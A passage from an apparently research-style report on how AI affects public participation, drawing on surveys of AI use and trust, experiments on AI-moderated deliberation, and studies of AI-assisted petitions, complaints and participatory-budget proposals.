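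Judgement is harder to test, but Ofcom has tested related online skills. In its autumn 2025 survey, 89% of adult internet users were confident online and 72% were confident that they could judge whether information was accurate. When Ofcom showed people examples, 88% of social media users aged 16 to 24 recognised a fake profile. People aged 25 to 34 and 35 to 44 were the most likely to misjudge it, at 17% and 15%, although they are very active online. Given a scam email, 82% of adults online said they would respond safely, down from 88% in 2022, though Ofcom's methods changed between the surveys.

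These results suggest that frequent use is not proof of good judgement. However, spotting a fake profile is different from noticing that a fluent chatbot answer gives the wrong closing date for a consultation. Someone who is wary of strangers online may still trust a reply on the council's own website.

People know in general that AI makes mistakes. DSIT found that 74% of UK adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, and in the Census data only 13.8% of people in households that used AI said they trusted the information it gave them. But a resident who reports distrusting chatbots in a survey can still copy a date from one because checking it would take ten minutes.

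### Are the gaps closing?

Chatbot use among Americans aged 65 and over nearly doubled, from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026). Use among adults under 30 rose from 55% to 66% over the same period, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 43 points. The gap between adults under 30 and people in their thirties and forties narrowed from 14 points to 5.

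Pew's first survey asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and its second asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up could have said yes to the first question but should say no to the second, so the real growth may be slightly larger than the surveys show.

The gap could close within several years if use keeps spreading to older age groups, but non-users' plans suggest it may take longer. Only about one in five American non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 40% said they were not at all likely to. People are often bad at predicting this, though, and many could end up using AI because a bank or council has built it into a service.

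The gender gap in AI use has narrowed most clearly. In 2024, American men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by 2026 the difference was negligible. Men are still more likely to use AI daily. In the March 2026 Census survey, 30% of male AI users had used it at work every day in the previous week, compared with 17% of female users. Training may reduce some of this gap. Bailey mentions Google research in which one session tripled daily AI use among British women, though Google has a commercial interest in that finding, and daily use may have been very low before the session.

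Voice might narrow the age gap, because speaking to a device requires no typing and little knowledge of menus. Smart speaker ownership offers some support for this. In Pew's 2026 survey, 24% of Americans aged 65 and over had a smart speaker, compared with 33% of adults under 30. This 9-point gap is much smaller than the 43-point gap for chatbots. The income gap narrowed less, with smart speakers in the homes of 27% of lower-income adults and 46% of upper-income ones, a difference of 19 points compared with 25 for chatbots. Playing the radio on a smart speaker is also much simpler than dictating an opinion on a bus route. A voice service on an ordinary telephone line would not require people to buy a new device.

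### Cannot or will not

Some people don't use AI because they lack something they would need, such as a connection, a suitable device, money, skill or an employer's permission. Others could use it but have decided not to. Surveys count both groups as non-users, but exclusion and refusal call for different responses.

Ford and Ford measured refusal directly, using a Census question on whether people had actively opted out of using AI. Among 2,062 non-users who gave a clear answer, 32.4% had opted out. Income and schooling had little to do with opting out, although both strongly predicted who used AI. Among non-users, women were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out. People aged 70 and over were 22 points less likely to have opted out than those under 30, perhaps because some older people knew too little about AI to reject it.

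The remaining two-thirds or so of non-users never made a deliberate decision against AI. Some will have had no use for it, so not all of them are excluded. But if people refuse AI at fairly similar rates across income and education levels, the higher rate of non-use among poorer and less educated people comes mainly from other causes, probably a lack of skill, practice or a suitable occasion to use it.

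Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why, and they could give more than one reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54% and distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use one was a major reason for 29% and a minor reason for another 26%. These percentages add up to far more than 100, so many people must be both reluctant to use chatbots and unsure how. Some who say they aren't interested may have thought it over, while others may say so because chatbots have always looked difficult.

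Surveys of why people are offline also give different answers. Ofcom found that 6% of UK adults had no internet at home, and 68% of them said they were not interested or saw no need, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026). DSIT surveyed people who were offline or wanted to be online more, and the most common reason they gave was a lack of skills or knowledge (39%), followed by a preference for doing things in person or by phone (35%) and being able to ask someone else (31%). Only 13% mentioned cost. The two surveys asked somewhat different people, but a researcher who read only Ofcom's could easily conclude that being offline is mostly a choice, while one who read only DSIT's could conclude that it is mostly due to a lack of skill.

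Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 100,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI could affect, and found that telling them what it can do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. Ford and Ford take this as a sign that some people choose not to use AI. But the main barriers the workers reported were employers' restrictions and a need for training, which exclude people in ways that an information campaign would not fix.

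A council could offer training sessions or a simpler chatbot to residents who don't know how to start using AI on its participation platform, but these wouldn't help residents who object to AI handling their words. A comment form that works without AI serves both groups. The council's records won't show which kind of resident filled in the form, or why others left the page, so it would have to ask them.

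## Does the presence of AI keep some people away?

A resident with a good internet connection and strong digital skills may still turn down a consultation because AI will moderate it or summarise what she writes. The AI penalty is the drop in people's willingness to take part, or in the quality they expect, when they learn that AI rather than a human will run part of a discussion. If this drop occurs mostly among people who distrust AI, it creates a deliberative divide, in which participation in public discussion is unequal because of people's attitudes to AI. Both terms come from a survey experiment in Germany that asked people about hypothetical discussions.

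### The German experiment

*Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 German adults. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from its online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read short descriptions of six tasks involved in running an online discussion, picked at random from a list of twelve. The list included choosing a balanced set of participants, summarising contributions, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating.

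Three of the six descriptions, again chosen at random, attributed the task to AI tools and the other three to humans. The rest of the wording stayed almost the same, so any average difference in the answers comes from the mention of AI. After each description, people rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated five statements about its likely quality, such as whether they trusted the process and whether it would be hard for people like them to be heard.

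The share of answers showing willingness to take part was 47.4% when humans did the task and 40.0% when AI did it. The share with favourable expectations of quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. On the seven-point scale, willingness dropped by 0.30 points and expected quality by 0.29. The drop in willingness is small compared with the differences between people (about 0.15 of a standard deviation), but the share of willing answers still fell by about a sixth.

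People objected most to AI handling information and arguments, for example by summarising contributions, mapping arguments or adding up opinions, but they rated AI and human fact-checkers about equally. This is a problem for public bodies because such work, known as sense-making, was the most common use of AI in the OECD's collection of cases. It usually happens out of sight, so residents can object only if they learn about it. A council that said nothing would avoid objections until somebody found out, but it could then lose more trust than if it had told residents early.

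At the end of the survey, the researchers asked the 761 people who had shown no interest at least once (a rating of 1 or 2) to explain why. Based on a language model's sorting of the replies, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. The 45% are about 340 people, a little under a fifth of everyone surveyed.

The study's design could exaggerate the penalty. Each person saw AI and human versions one after another, which invites comparison, whereas a resident who gets a letter sees only one. The descriptions also opened with the words "AI tools", while a real consultation might mention AI in a privacy notice that few people read. But everyone in the sample had already agreed to answer surveys online, and only about 2% were over 75, so the people most wary of digital tools are probably missing. The penalty among them could be larger.

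### How much attitudes to AI change the penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked how far people agreed with five statements about the dangers of AI, such as job losses and the manipulation of voters. They averaged the answers into a risk score from 1 to 7, and the average person scored 4.58. In the full model, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch published in the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, mentioning AI changes a person's willingness to take part by

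−0.296 − 0.125 × (risk score − 4.58)

if that person's other attitudes to AI are average. Someone with an average risk score therefore loses about 0.30 points. One standard deviation of the risk score is 1.33 points, so someone who is one standard deviation more worried than average loses 0.296 + 0.125 × 1.33, or about 0.46. Someone who is less worried by the same amount loses about 0.13. The penalty for the worried person is more than three times as large, but it is still less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

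Three other attitudes also changed the size of the penalty. The table gives the same calculation for each of them.

| Attitude (scale of 1 to 7) | Change in the AI effect per point | Effect of mentioning AI, one standard deviation below average | Effect of mentioning AI, one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as risky | −0.125 | −0.13 | −0.46 |
| Sees benefits in AI | +0.074 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
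| Thinks AI can have human traits, such as humour | +0.100 | −0.45 | −0.14 |
| Uses AI often | +0.035 | −0.35 | −0.24 |

These effects add up. The model predicts that a person one standard deviation more favourable than average on all four will be slightly more interested in a discussion that AI helps to run (about +0.18), and that a person one standard deviation less favourable on all four will be less interested (about −0.77).

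General attitudes to technology made no difference. People who felt that technology added to their stress minded AI moderators no more than others did.

Other things being equal, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more interested than others in discussions run by humans. So the people AI puts off don't dislike public discussion in general, and a city that adds AI to its discussions could lose some residents who would otherwise have come.

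### Is this divide separate from education and income?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that the new divide depends on people's beliefs about AI rather than their schooling or social background. If so, an organiser who checks only participants' age, education and income would not notice it.

In the German data, education and income did not predict how willing people were to take part. But this result combines the AI and human versions, so it doesn't show whether AI deters less educated people more. If graduates and non-graduates were about equally interested overall, but non-graduates reacted twice as badly to AI, the overall figures for education would hardly reveal the difference.

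To find out, the researchers would have to test whether the effect of AI varies with education, as they did with attitudes to AI. The full models in the supplement don't test this for education, income, age or gender, which appear only as general predictors of willingness or expected quality. The researchers' data are public, so someone else could run the test.

Even that test could miss an indirect effect of education, because the models hold attitudes to AI constant. If schooling makes people less afraid of AI, and less fear means a smaller penalty, then schooling matters, but its effect appears in the model as an effect of fear. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch themselves write that they do not know how attitudes to AI are spread across society, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the divide is separate.

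Age and education probably affect the penalty indirectly through experience with AI, since older and less educated people use it less. This effect is probably weak, because in the German model the penalty differs by only about 0.2 points between someone who never uses AI and someone who uses it very often. Fear of AI and the belief that it can have human traits matter more, but the study does not report how these vary with age or education.

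Ford and Ford found that Americans' decisions to opt out of AI had little to do with income or schooling, which gives the researchers' view some support. Refusing to use a chatbot is different from staying away from a council meeting that uses one, but both probably come from the same distrust.

In the German data, age has a clearer effect on participation than education does, whether people or AI run the discussion. Each extra year of age lowered willingness to participate by about 0.008 points. A 70-year-old would therefore score about 0.3 points below a 30-year-old with the same attitudes, which matches the average drop in willingness when AI takes over a task. If older people also turn out to be more worried about AI, the two disadvantages would add up.

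The divide may well be partly separate from social background, but nobody has shown this yet. A separate divide would still do harm, because a resident with little schooling who also fears AI would have two reasons to stay away.

### What happens when people meet the AI

People who take part in discussions with AI often respond well to it. The best-known example is the British test of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) look back on that experiment, whose results several of them published in 2024.

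People in groups of up to five each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predicted rankings as if the members had voted. Members saw the winning statements, ranked them and wrote criticisms. The system used these to produce a revised version.

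Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups ended up less divided than when they started. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Most participants felt they had influenced the result. The main findings held in a demographically representative British sample.

In the Swiss test of a discussion bot, participants could see that they were dealing with AI. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, had chat groups of four or five people discuss for ten minutes whether health services should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from 66 experts' answers. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with this list and posted an argument that nobody had raised.

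The researchers ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. In the larger one, some groups saw the bot as "Alex (Moderator)" and others as "Alex (AI Moderator)". Groups made an average of 15.4 different arguments without the bot, 16.6 (8% more) when it was labelled as AI, and 17.4 when it was not. The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant.

However, participants in the larger experiment felt that the discussion was less representative when a moderator bot took part, and that people had less opportunity to contribute. The drop in perceived representativeness was almost the same with and without the AI label, so it probably came from the interruptions rather than from distrust of AI. The bot also did not even out how much each person wrote.

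Vuk and colleagues note that real contact with a bot showed no penalty in their study, while a hypothetical description did in the German one. One explanation is that people lose their doubts once they see what the AI does. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a researcher's description of work in progress, offers some support for this. Participants read heated online exchanges followed by a calming message from a facilitator, which was identical except that it was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Participants rated the AI as colder and less competent, but those who had seen the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than those who had not. A follow-up with live conversations is still under way.

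### Who is missing from these experiments

The other explanation is that the German study and the discussion experiments measure different things. People in the German study were deciding whether to take part, while those in the discussion experiments had already joined a chat group.

Suppose a council invites 100 residents to a discussion. If a human runs it, 40 accept. If the invitation mentions AI, 34 accept. Those 34 may enjoy the discussion, make better arguments and recommend the AI moderator. A survey of them would show high satisfaction, but it would leave out the six additional people who would have come if a human had run the discussion.

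Paying participants makes the problem worse, because the fee gives them a reason to stay that is unrelated to the topic or the moderator. Vuk and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them only if they contributed. The chat software assigned people to groups with or without a bot after they had arrived. People who distrusted AI enough to avoid it therefore had little chance to show this by staying away.

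Online workers also differ from the public in other ways. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), which tested AI agents in a consultation about a fictional city, warns that its paid participants had no stake in the city's future. They were mostly white, educated and comfortable online. Their comments were mostly positive, while residents of Lausanne, whose local project had inspired the study, had left much more negative comments under newspaper articles. The paper suggests that the design of comment sections explains part of this difference.

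Tessler and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They trained their system with 2,110 people from a crowdsourcing site, and people over 65 were under-represented in that group. They also write that any real use would have to reach people with few technical skills, and they leave open whether people would take part in good faith when a real political decision depended on the result. A representative sample does not fully solve this problem, because it can match the population on age and gender and still consist of people who were willing to join an online study.

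The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform has been tested more realistically. Its software manages the speaking queue and agenda of a video discussion and prompts quiet participants to speak, so the group needs no human moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, report that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. These users accepted automated moderation, but the total does not show how many others declined to use the platform.

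In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues compare this platform with human moderation in Finland. They recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 for a "citizens' parliament" on drug policy and fuel prices, then randomly assigned each person to an in-person meeting, a video call with a human moderator, or the automated platform. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three, and a trial in Nepal with more technical difficulties had mostly similar results.

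This study comes closest to a real invitation, because the organisers approached ordinary people rather than waiting for volunteers. But their hypotheses concern opinions and knowledge, not attendance. About 98% of the people in the original sample did not take part, so all three groups came from the other 2%. To measure whether AI keeps people away, the organisers would have had to tell people which format they would get before asking them to accept.

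Gelauff and colleagues also name reasons for staying away besides distrust. People need some digital skill and a quiet room to join an online discussion, and an invitee in a crowded flat may have neither. They suggest training, or payments that people could spend on a better connection or childcare.

### Does the penalty appear in other countries?

The same two researchers, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), ran a related experiment in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain, reported in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. They asked people to name a political issue that mattered to them, then described a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk, either through a human or through an AI chatbot. Each person saw only one version.

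The AI version did not reduce willingness to take part in either country. The effect was +0.02 in the US and −0.03 in Britain, on the same kind of seven-point scale as in Germany. The margins of error extend to about −0.2, which rules out a penalty as large as the German one for this kind of contact. The researchers suggest that few people wanted to talk to their opponents anyway, so AI had little room to lower interest further. This can only be part of the answer, because average willingness was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in Britain, not much below the 3.95 in Germany, where AI still made a difference. It may also have mattered that each person saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

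The penalty was clear in both countries on five other measures. People found outreach by AI less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, and they rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower on the seven-point scale. If residents react to a council in the same way, it could lose trust while attendance stays steady, and the loss might show only when fewer people answer the next invitation. However, people may judge a council more kindly than a rival campaign.

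Worry about AI again made several of these judgements harsher in both countries. It also made people in the US less willing to talk to the AI, but had no clear effect on willingness in Britain.

The British results also suggest that AI could bring some people in, because respondents who usually avoid political conversations reacted better to the chatbot than others did. In the model, AI raised willingness by about 0.2 points for someone one standard deviation more avoidant than average and lowered it by nearly 0.3 for someone one standard deviation less avoidant. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. People who dread arguments may find a machine less intimidating. Public meetings tend to miss shy residents, so an optional chatbot could draw in some of them even while it puts off other people.

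### What a test with real invitations would need

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call for studies that record whether people accept an actual invitation. A city could run one during an ordinary consultation. It would post letters to a random sample of residents, telling half that AI will summarise their comments and half that staff will, and then do as it had told each group. The letters would also reach people who are not on any online panel. The German cycling consultations have already shown that cities can randomise invitations.

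Such a test would have to be large. If about 2.2% of people accept, as in Finland, and AI cuts this by the same proportion as in the German survey, acceptance would fall to about 1.9%. To detect that difference reliably, the city would need to send roughly 26,000 letters of each kind. Comparing the effect on people with and without a degree would take several times as many. Fewer would be enough if the invitation asked for something easier than a citizens' parliament and more people accepted.

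## Does AI writing help give weaker writers a stronger voice?

A resident who takes part usually has to put her case in writing. People with more schooling have had more practice at this, which shows in their proposals, petitions and complaints. An AI tool can turn a few rough sentences into a clear page, so it could help weak writers most. But it could instead mainly help confident writers, who are more likely to use it.

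### The case for levelling

The strongest evidence that AI narrows the gap comes from a randomised experiment in Argentina. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 between September and November 2025. The lower-education group (520 people) had a high school diploma and had completed at most half of a further course or degree, while the higher-education group (654 people) had completed more than half.

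Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to write a reply that answered three questions about what had gone wrong and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. An AI model marked the answers. Two economics students marked a tenth of them by hand, and their marks largely matched the model's.

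Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the lower-education group. Access to the AI assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the lower-education group and 0.834 in the higher-education group, which narrowed the gap to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size. Lower-education people with AI did much better than higher-education people without it. Scores improved for content as well as writing, so the assistant did more than correct grammar.

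The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions. The higher-education group scored 0.200 above the lower-education group among people who had been given AI access and 0.300 above it among those who had not, a difference small enough to be chance. On average, AI access did not make either group's follow-up answers worse, and it slightly improved those of lower-education participants. But people who asked for a lot of help and spent little time on the task remembered far less than those who asked for as much help and took longer. This matters when a planner calls a resident about her polished proposal, because she then has to explain it herself.

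Participants with more education gave the assistant more detailed instructions. Those with less education were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its full text into their answer, though most people in both groups did so.

The experiment has two important limits as evidence about civic participation. The task came from business, and the report contained everything needed to solve it. A comment on a street plan depends on what the writer has seen and wants, which the assistant can't look up. The participants also belonged to survey panels and had to use a personal computer, a rule that excluded people with less schooling somewhat more often. The results therefore describe what AI does for people who are already at a computer with the assistant open.

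### Why the average gap can still grow

AI can help less educated users more and still widen the gap between education groups, if fewer people in the less educated group use it. The Argentine figures allow a rough calculation. Set the lower-education group's average score without AI at 0, so that the higher-education group's is 0.548. If a share L of the lower group uses AI, its average rises to 1.242 × L. If a share H of the higher group does, its average rises to 0.548 + 0.834 × H. The gap between them is then

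0.548 + 0.834 × H − 1.242 × L

The gap shrinks only if 0.834 × H is less than 1.242 × L, so H must be less than about 1.49 times L. The table applies this formula to some of the American usage figures reported earlier.

| Who uses AI | Higher-education share | Lower-education share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Workers using AI to interpret, translate or summarise: bachelor's degree and some college | 46% | 25% | 0.62 |
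| The same task: bachelor's degree and high school or less | 46% | 16% | 0.73 |
| Personal use of generative AI: bachelor's degree and high school | 67% | 46% | 0.54 |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of the gap on any real platform. It combines American usage with Argentine gains from a business task. It assumes that people who choose to use AI gain as much as the average participant, that everyone has an equally good tool, and that non-users write as they did before. The Argentine gains are also averaged over everyone with access to the assistant, about 84% of whom used it. Counting only users would make both gains larger, but the threshold would stay near 1.5.

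The threshold shows how close the result is. With personal use at 67% and 46%, AI leaves the gap almost unchanged. The threshold also shows why evidence from AI users alone can mislead. A council that compared only the AI-assisted comments it received might see near equality, while people who wrote unaided fell further behind.

A platform can increase use of an AI assistant among people with both lower and higher education by building it into its own form. In the Argentine experiment, 81% of the lower-education group and 86% of the higher-education group used the assistant when it was on the page. Change.org took this approach in 2023.

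### What happened when Change.org added an AI writer

The petition site's tool drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and compared changes in the three countries' petitions with changes in Australia's over the same weeks. Petitions in all four countries had followed similar trends before the launch, so a sudden difference afterwards probably came from the tool.

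After the launch, the median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more similar to one another in meaning, with the average similarity score rising by 23%. Petition titles had mostly used short verbs such as "stop" and "let", but verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common.

Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but these petitions did not get ten signatures or one comment within 30 days any more often. The researchers chose these low thresholds because most petitions never get that far. The share with a comment fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may have made no difference, but a large improvement is very unlikely.

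The number of people writing petitions stayed within the range the researchers forecast from earlier trends. So the tool does not seem to have brought in new writers, although the forecast is a weaker test than the comparison with Australia.

Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions. Those who had the tool only for their second petition wrote more the second time, but the share receiving a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. Second petitions tended to do worse with or without AI, which accounts for part of this fall. The people most relevant to whether AI helps weaker writers catch up are the 2,697 whose first petition had received no comment within 30 days. Among them, those who had the AI tool for their second petition did no better than those who didn't.

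An unsuccessful petitioner isn't necessarily a weak writer, and the researchers had no data on education or income. They measured access to the tool rather than use, though they estimate it wrote over half the petitions in the eleven weeks. The model dates from 2023, and a current one would write better. But the raters already preferred the AI-era petitions, so better prose alone may not be enough.

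### Three explanations for the lack of improvement

Corpus and colleagues offer three possible reasons, none of which their data can settle.

One possible explanation is that the tool improved the wording without improving the substance. A petition about a local library needs local knowledge, such as who uses it and which councillor wants to close it, but the tool has only the short description the user typed. Petition titles became less specific after the launch, which supports this explanation.

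Another explanation is that readers suspected AI and trusted the petitions less. Change.org did not tell readers that AI might have written a petition, which counts against this explanation, but readers may have recognised the style. Suspicion could also have grown since 2023 as AI prose has become more familiar.

The last explanation is that someone who wrote a petition in two minutes may feel less attached to it and do less to spread it. This fits what researchers know about online petitions, which rely on people sharing them with friends and on social media. Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions tended to succeed, perhaps partly because careful writing was a sign of a determined organiser. After the launch, the link between good writing and success weakened or even reversed. Corpus and colleagues suggest making the tool a little harder to use, for example by asking for a longer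 description or prompting people to edit the draft. Change.org has gone the other way, and by early 2026 some visitors to its home page could start a petition only through a box that launches the AI tool.

Competition for signatures may also play a part: if most petitions become more polished at once, few gain an advantage.

### Where better writing does seem to pay

A complaint, unlike a petition, doesn't need supporters. One official or company employee reads it and decides what to do.

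In the United States, people can complain about banks and lenders to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, and the company responds. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1.13 million of these complaints from 2015 to 2024. By March 2024, detection software classed 9.8% of new complaints as very likely AI-written. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of the likely AI complaints and 39.9% of the likely human ones.

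People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked for something that affected AI use but not the outcome directly. For each complainant's postal area, they used how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both measures helped predict AI use after ChatGPT's release, and neither had predicted relief before it. The researchers estimated from these measures that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. This relies on the assumption that nothing else linked these areas to better outcomes after ChatGPT appeared.

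Shin and colleagues also found that the people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. In three experiments, they asked 1,010 people, some with experience in finance, to act as complaint handlers. Participants were slightly more willing (0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale) to offer compensation when ChatGPT had edited a complaint for style without changing its facts.

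These results matter because outcomes were unequal before AI. *Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (2021), which studied complaints to the same agency, found that people in poor areas with a large African American population were about 30% less likely to get money back than people in richer areas with a small one, even though they complained just as often.

Style probably explains only part of that difference. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database yields...* describes research finding that consumers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach supporting documents. A tool that only polishes sentences would not add a missing request, allegation or document, so one that asked "What do you want the company to do?" and "Do you have a receipt?" could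 do more for someone who has never complained before.

Complaints to a financial regulator differ from comments on a town plan because a wronged customer has a factual claim and often a legal right, while a resident who wants a crossing is competing with other good uses of public money.

### Who writes to public bodies with AI?

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that about 18% of the text in complaints to the same agency came from AI by late 2024. Their figure is higher than Shin and colleagues' partly because it covers a later period and is not limited to near-certain cases. Surveys suggest that educated people use AI more, but AI's share of the complaint text was higher in areas with fewer graduates than their state's median (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). The gap between highly urban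 areas (18.2%) and other areas (10.9%) was much wider.

The two education figures describe areas, not individuals. If they applied to individuals, the formula above would give a gap of about 0.45, smaller than the gap without AI. But the people who write complaints in a less educated area may be its better educated residents, and the figures leave out everyone who had a grievance and never wrote. Still, they show that surveys of general AI use may be a poor guide to whether people use AI to write a difficult letter. Shin and colleagues found a similar pattern for language, with AI use growing first in areas where many residents spoke another language at home and only later evening out.

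Formal consultations by US federal agencies may follow a different pattern, since well-resourced organisations have long dominated them. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, point out that AI could help ordinary people understand dense rules and write useful comments, but that those organisations may be able to use it better. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a submission to the US communications regulator by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT. Detection software flagged it as partly AI-written but found almost no AI text in the opening sections, which read like the work of specialist lawyers. A company can thus combine AI with legal expertise that a resident may lack.

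AI can also tell people where to complain. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025 to nearly 3,500, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The Ombudsman's office reported that chatbots were directing more people to it. This may be an exception to the Change.org finding that AI brought in nobody new, because people who ask a chatbot about an unanswered letter may never have heard of an ombudsman, whereas visitors to a petition site already know that it exists.

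### How readers see the person behind the text

AI also changes what readers think of the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political questions such as immigration and healthcare. An AI model then wrote a version for each writer to edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

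Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were clearer, better informed and more confident. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket rose about fivefold, and the odds for a higher income bracket rose more than fourfold. Readers were also much more likely to take these writers for native English speakers.

AI assistance made writers seem more confident, by about 18 points on a 100-point scale for those whose own writing seemed least confident and by under 3 points for those who already seemed very confident. Readers also gave more money to AI-assisted writers in a game that measures trust, and the AI-assisted text moved their opinions slightly further. This is good evidence that AI can help weak writers get a more respectful reading if someone reads their text. The researchers paid their readers, but petition writers can't count on anyone reading what they write.

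AI help makes writing a less accurate reflection of the writer. It made people's opinions seem more extreme and their emotions milder, with less anger and more optimism. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but they edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Warning them about these changes made no reliable difference.

If residents of a poor estate send a council AI-assisted comments, officials may assume the comments came from the well-off residents who usually respond. Hiding writers' backgrounds may protect them from prejudice, but it also makes the participation gap harder to see from the text. A short optional question about the respondent's background would be more reliable than guessing from the prose.

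In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2025) showed 214 civil servants in China examples of messages. The civil servants found the AI-edited versions clearer, more polite and easier to answer, although those versions did not consistently convey urgency. This hardly matters for a routine request, but a resident reporting a gas smell needs to convey urgency.

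### How public bodies are responding

Ombudsman Western Australia's guidance for government agencies, *AI in complaints* (2026), notes that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and that clearer complaints help agencies too. It also lists signs of AI text, including very formal language, rigid structure and repeated phrases.

In England, Bradford Council's *Guidance on using AI to write your complaint* warns residents that AI can exaggerate, cite the wrong law and leave out personal circumstances. The council prefers to hear from people in their own words, but promises to treat all complaints equally however they are written. That promise matters to a resident who can't easily explain herself without AI, because she may read the stated preference as a reason not to use it.

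Volume could become a bigger problem than style. Dorset Council, also in England, received 2,400 complaints in 2025–26, up from under 800 five years earlier, according to the local radio station Keep 106. Officers told councillors that residents often used AI to write them and that the complaints were longer, more complex and often aggressive in tone. Entering them into the council's system takes up all of one officer's time, and senior officers want to limit what counts as an official complaint. The council's figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused, since people also complain more when services get worse. But a stricter definition would affect everyone, including people who had only just found a way to complain.

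### Drafting proposals in São Paulo

In participatory budgeting, a good idea can fail early because the proposal is poorly written. Residents have to turn a complaint into a project that a city can cost, and few cities have enough staff to help them all. Sousa, Machado and Vaz (2025), in *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation*, propose an AI assistant for Participe+, São Paulo's participation platform. It would ask what problem the resident wants to solve, who would benefit and what the project needs, and then write a draft. It could also search for similar proposals and flag ideas that break the budget rules.

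In one worked example, a resident called Ana types "Computer lab for kids". The assistant asks her two questions, and she explains that local students lack internet access for homework and that the community centre could hold about ten computers. The assistant then writes a full proposal and finds another resident's idea for free Wi-Fi at the same centre, so the two residents could combine their efforts.

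The researchers present Ana as still the author, but the draft includes an estimated cost of $15,000, more than 200 beneficiaries and training for volunteers, none of which she mentioned. If the city's data support these additions, they could save her hours of work. If the assistant guessed, voters will read its guesses as Ana's claims, and she may have to defend them. The Argentine and British experiments suggest that many people would submit such a draft unchanged. A safer design would mark every figure that the resident did not supply and ask her to confirm or delete it.

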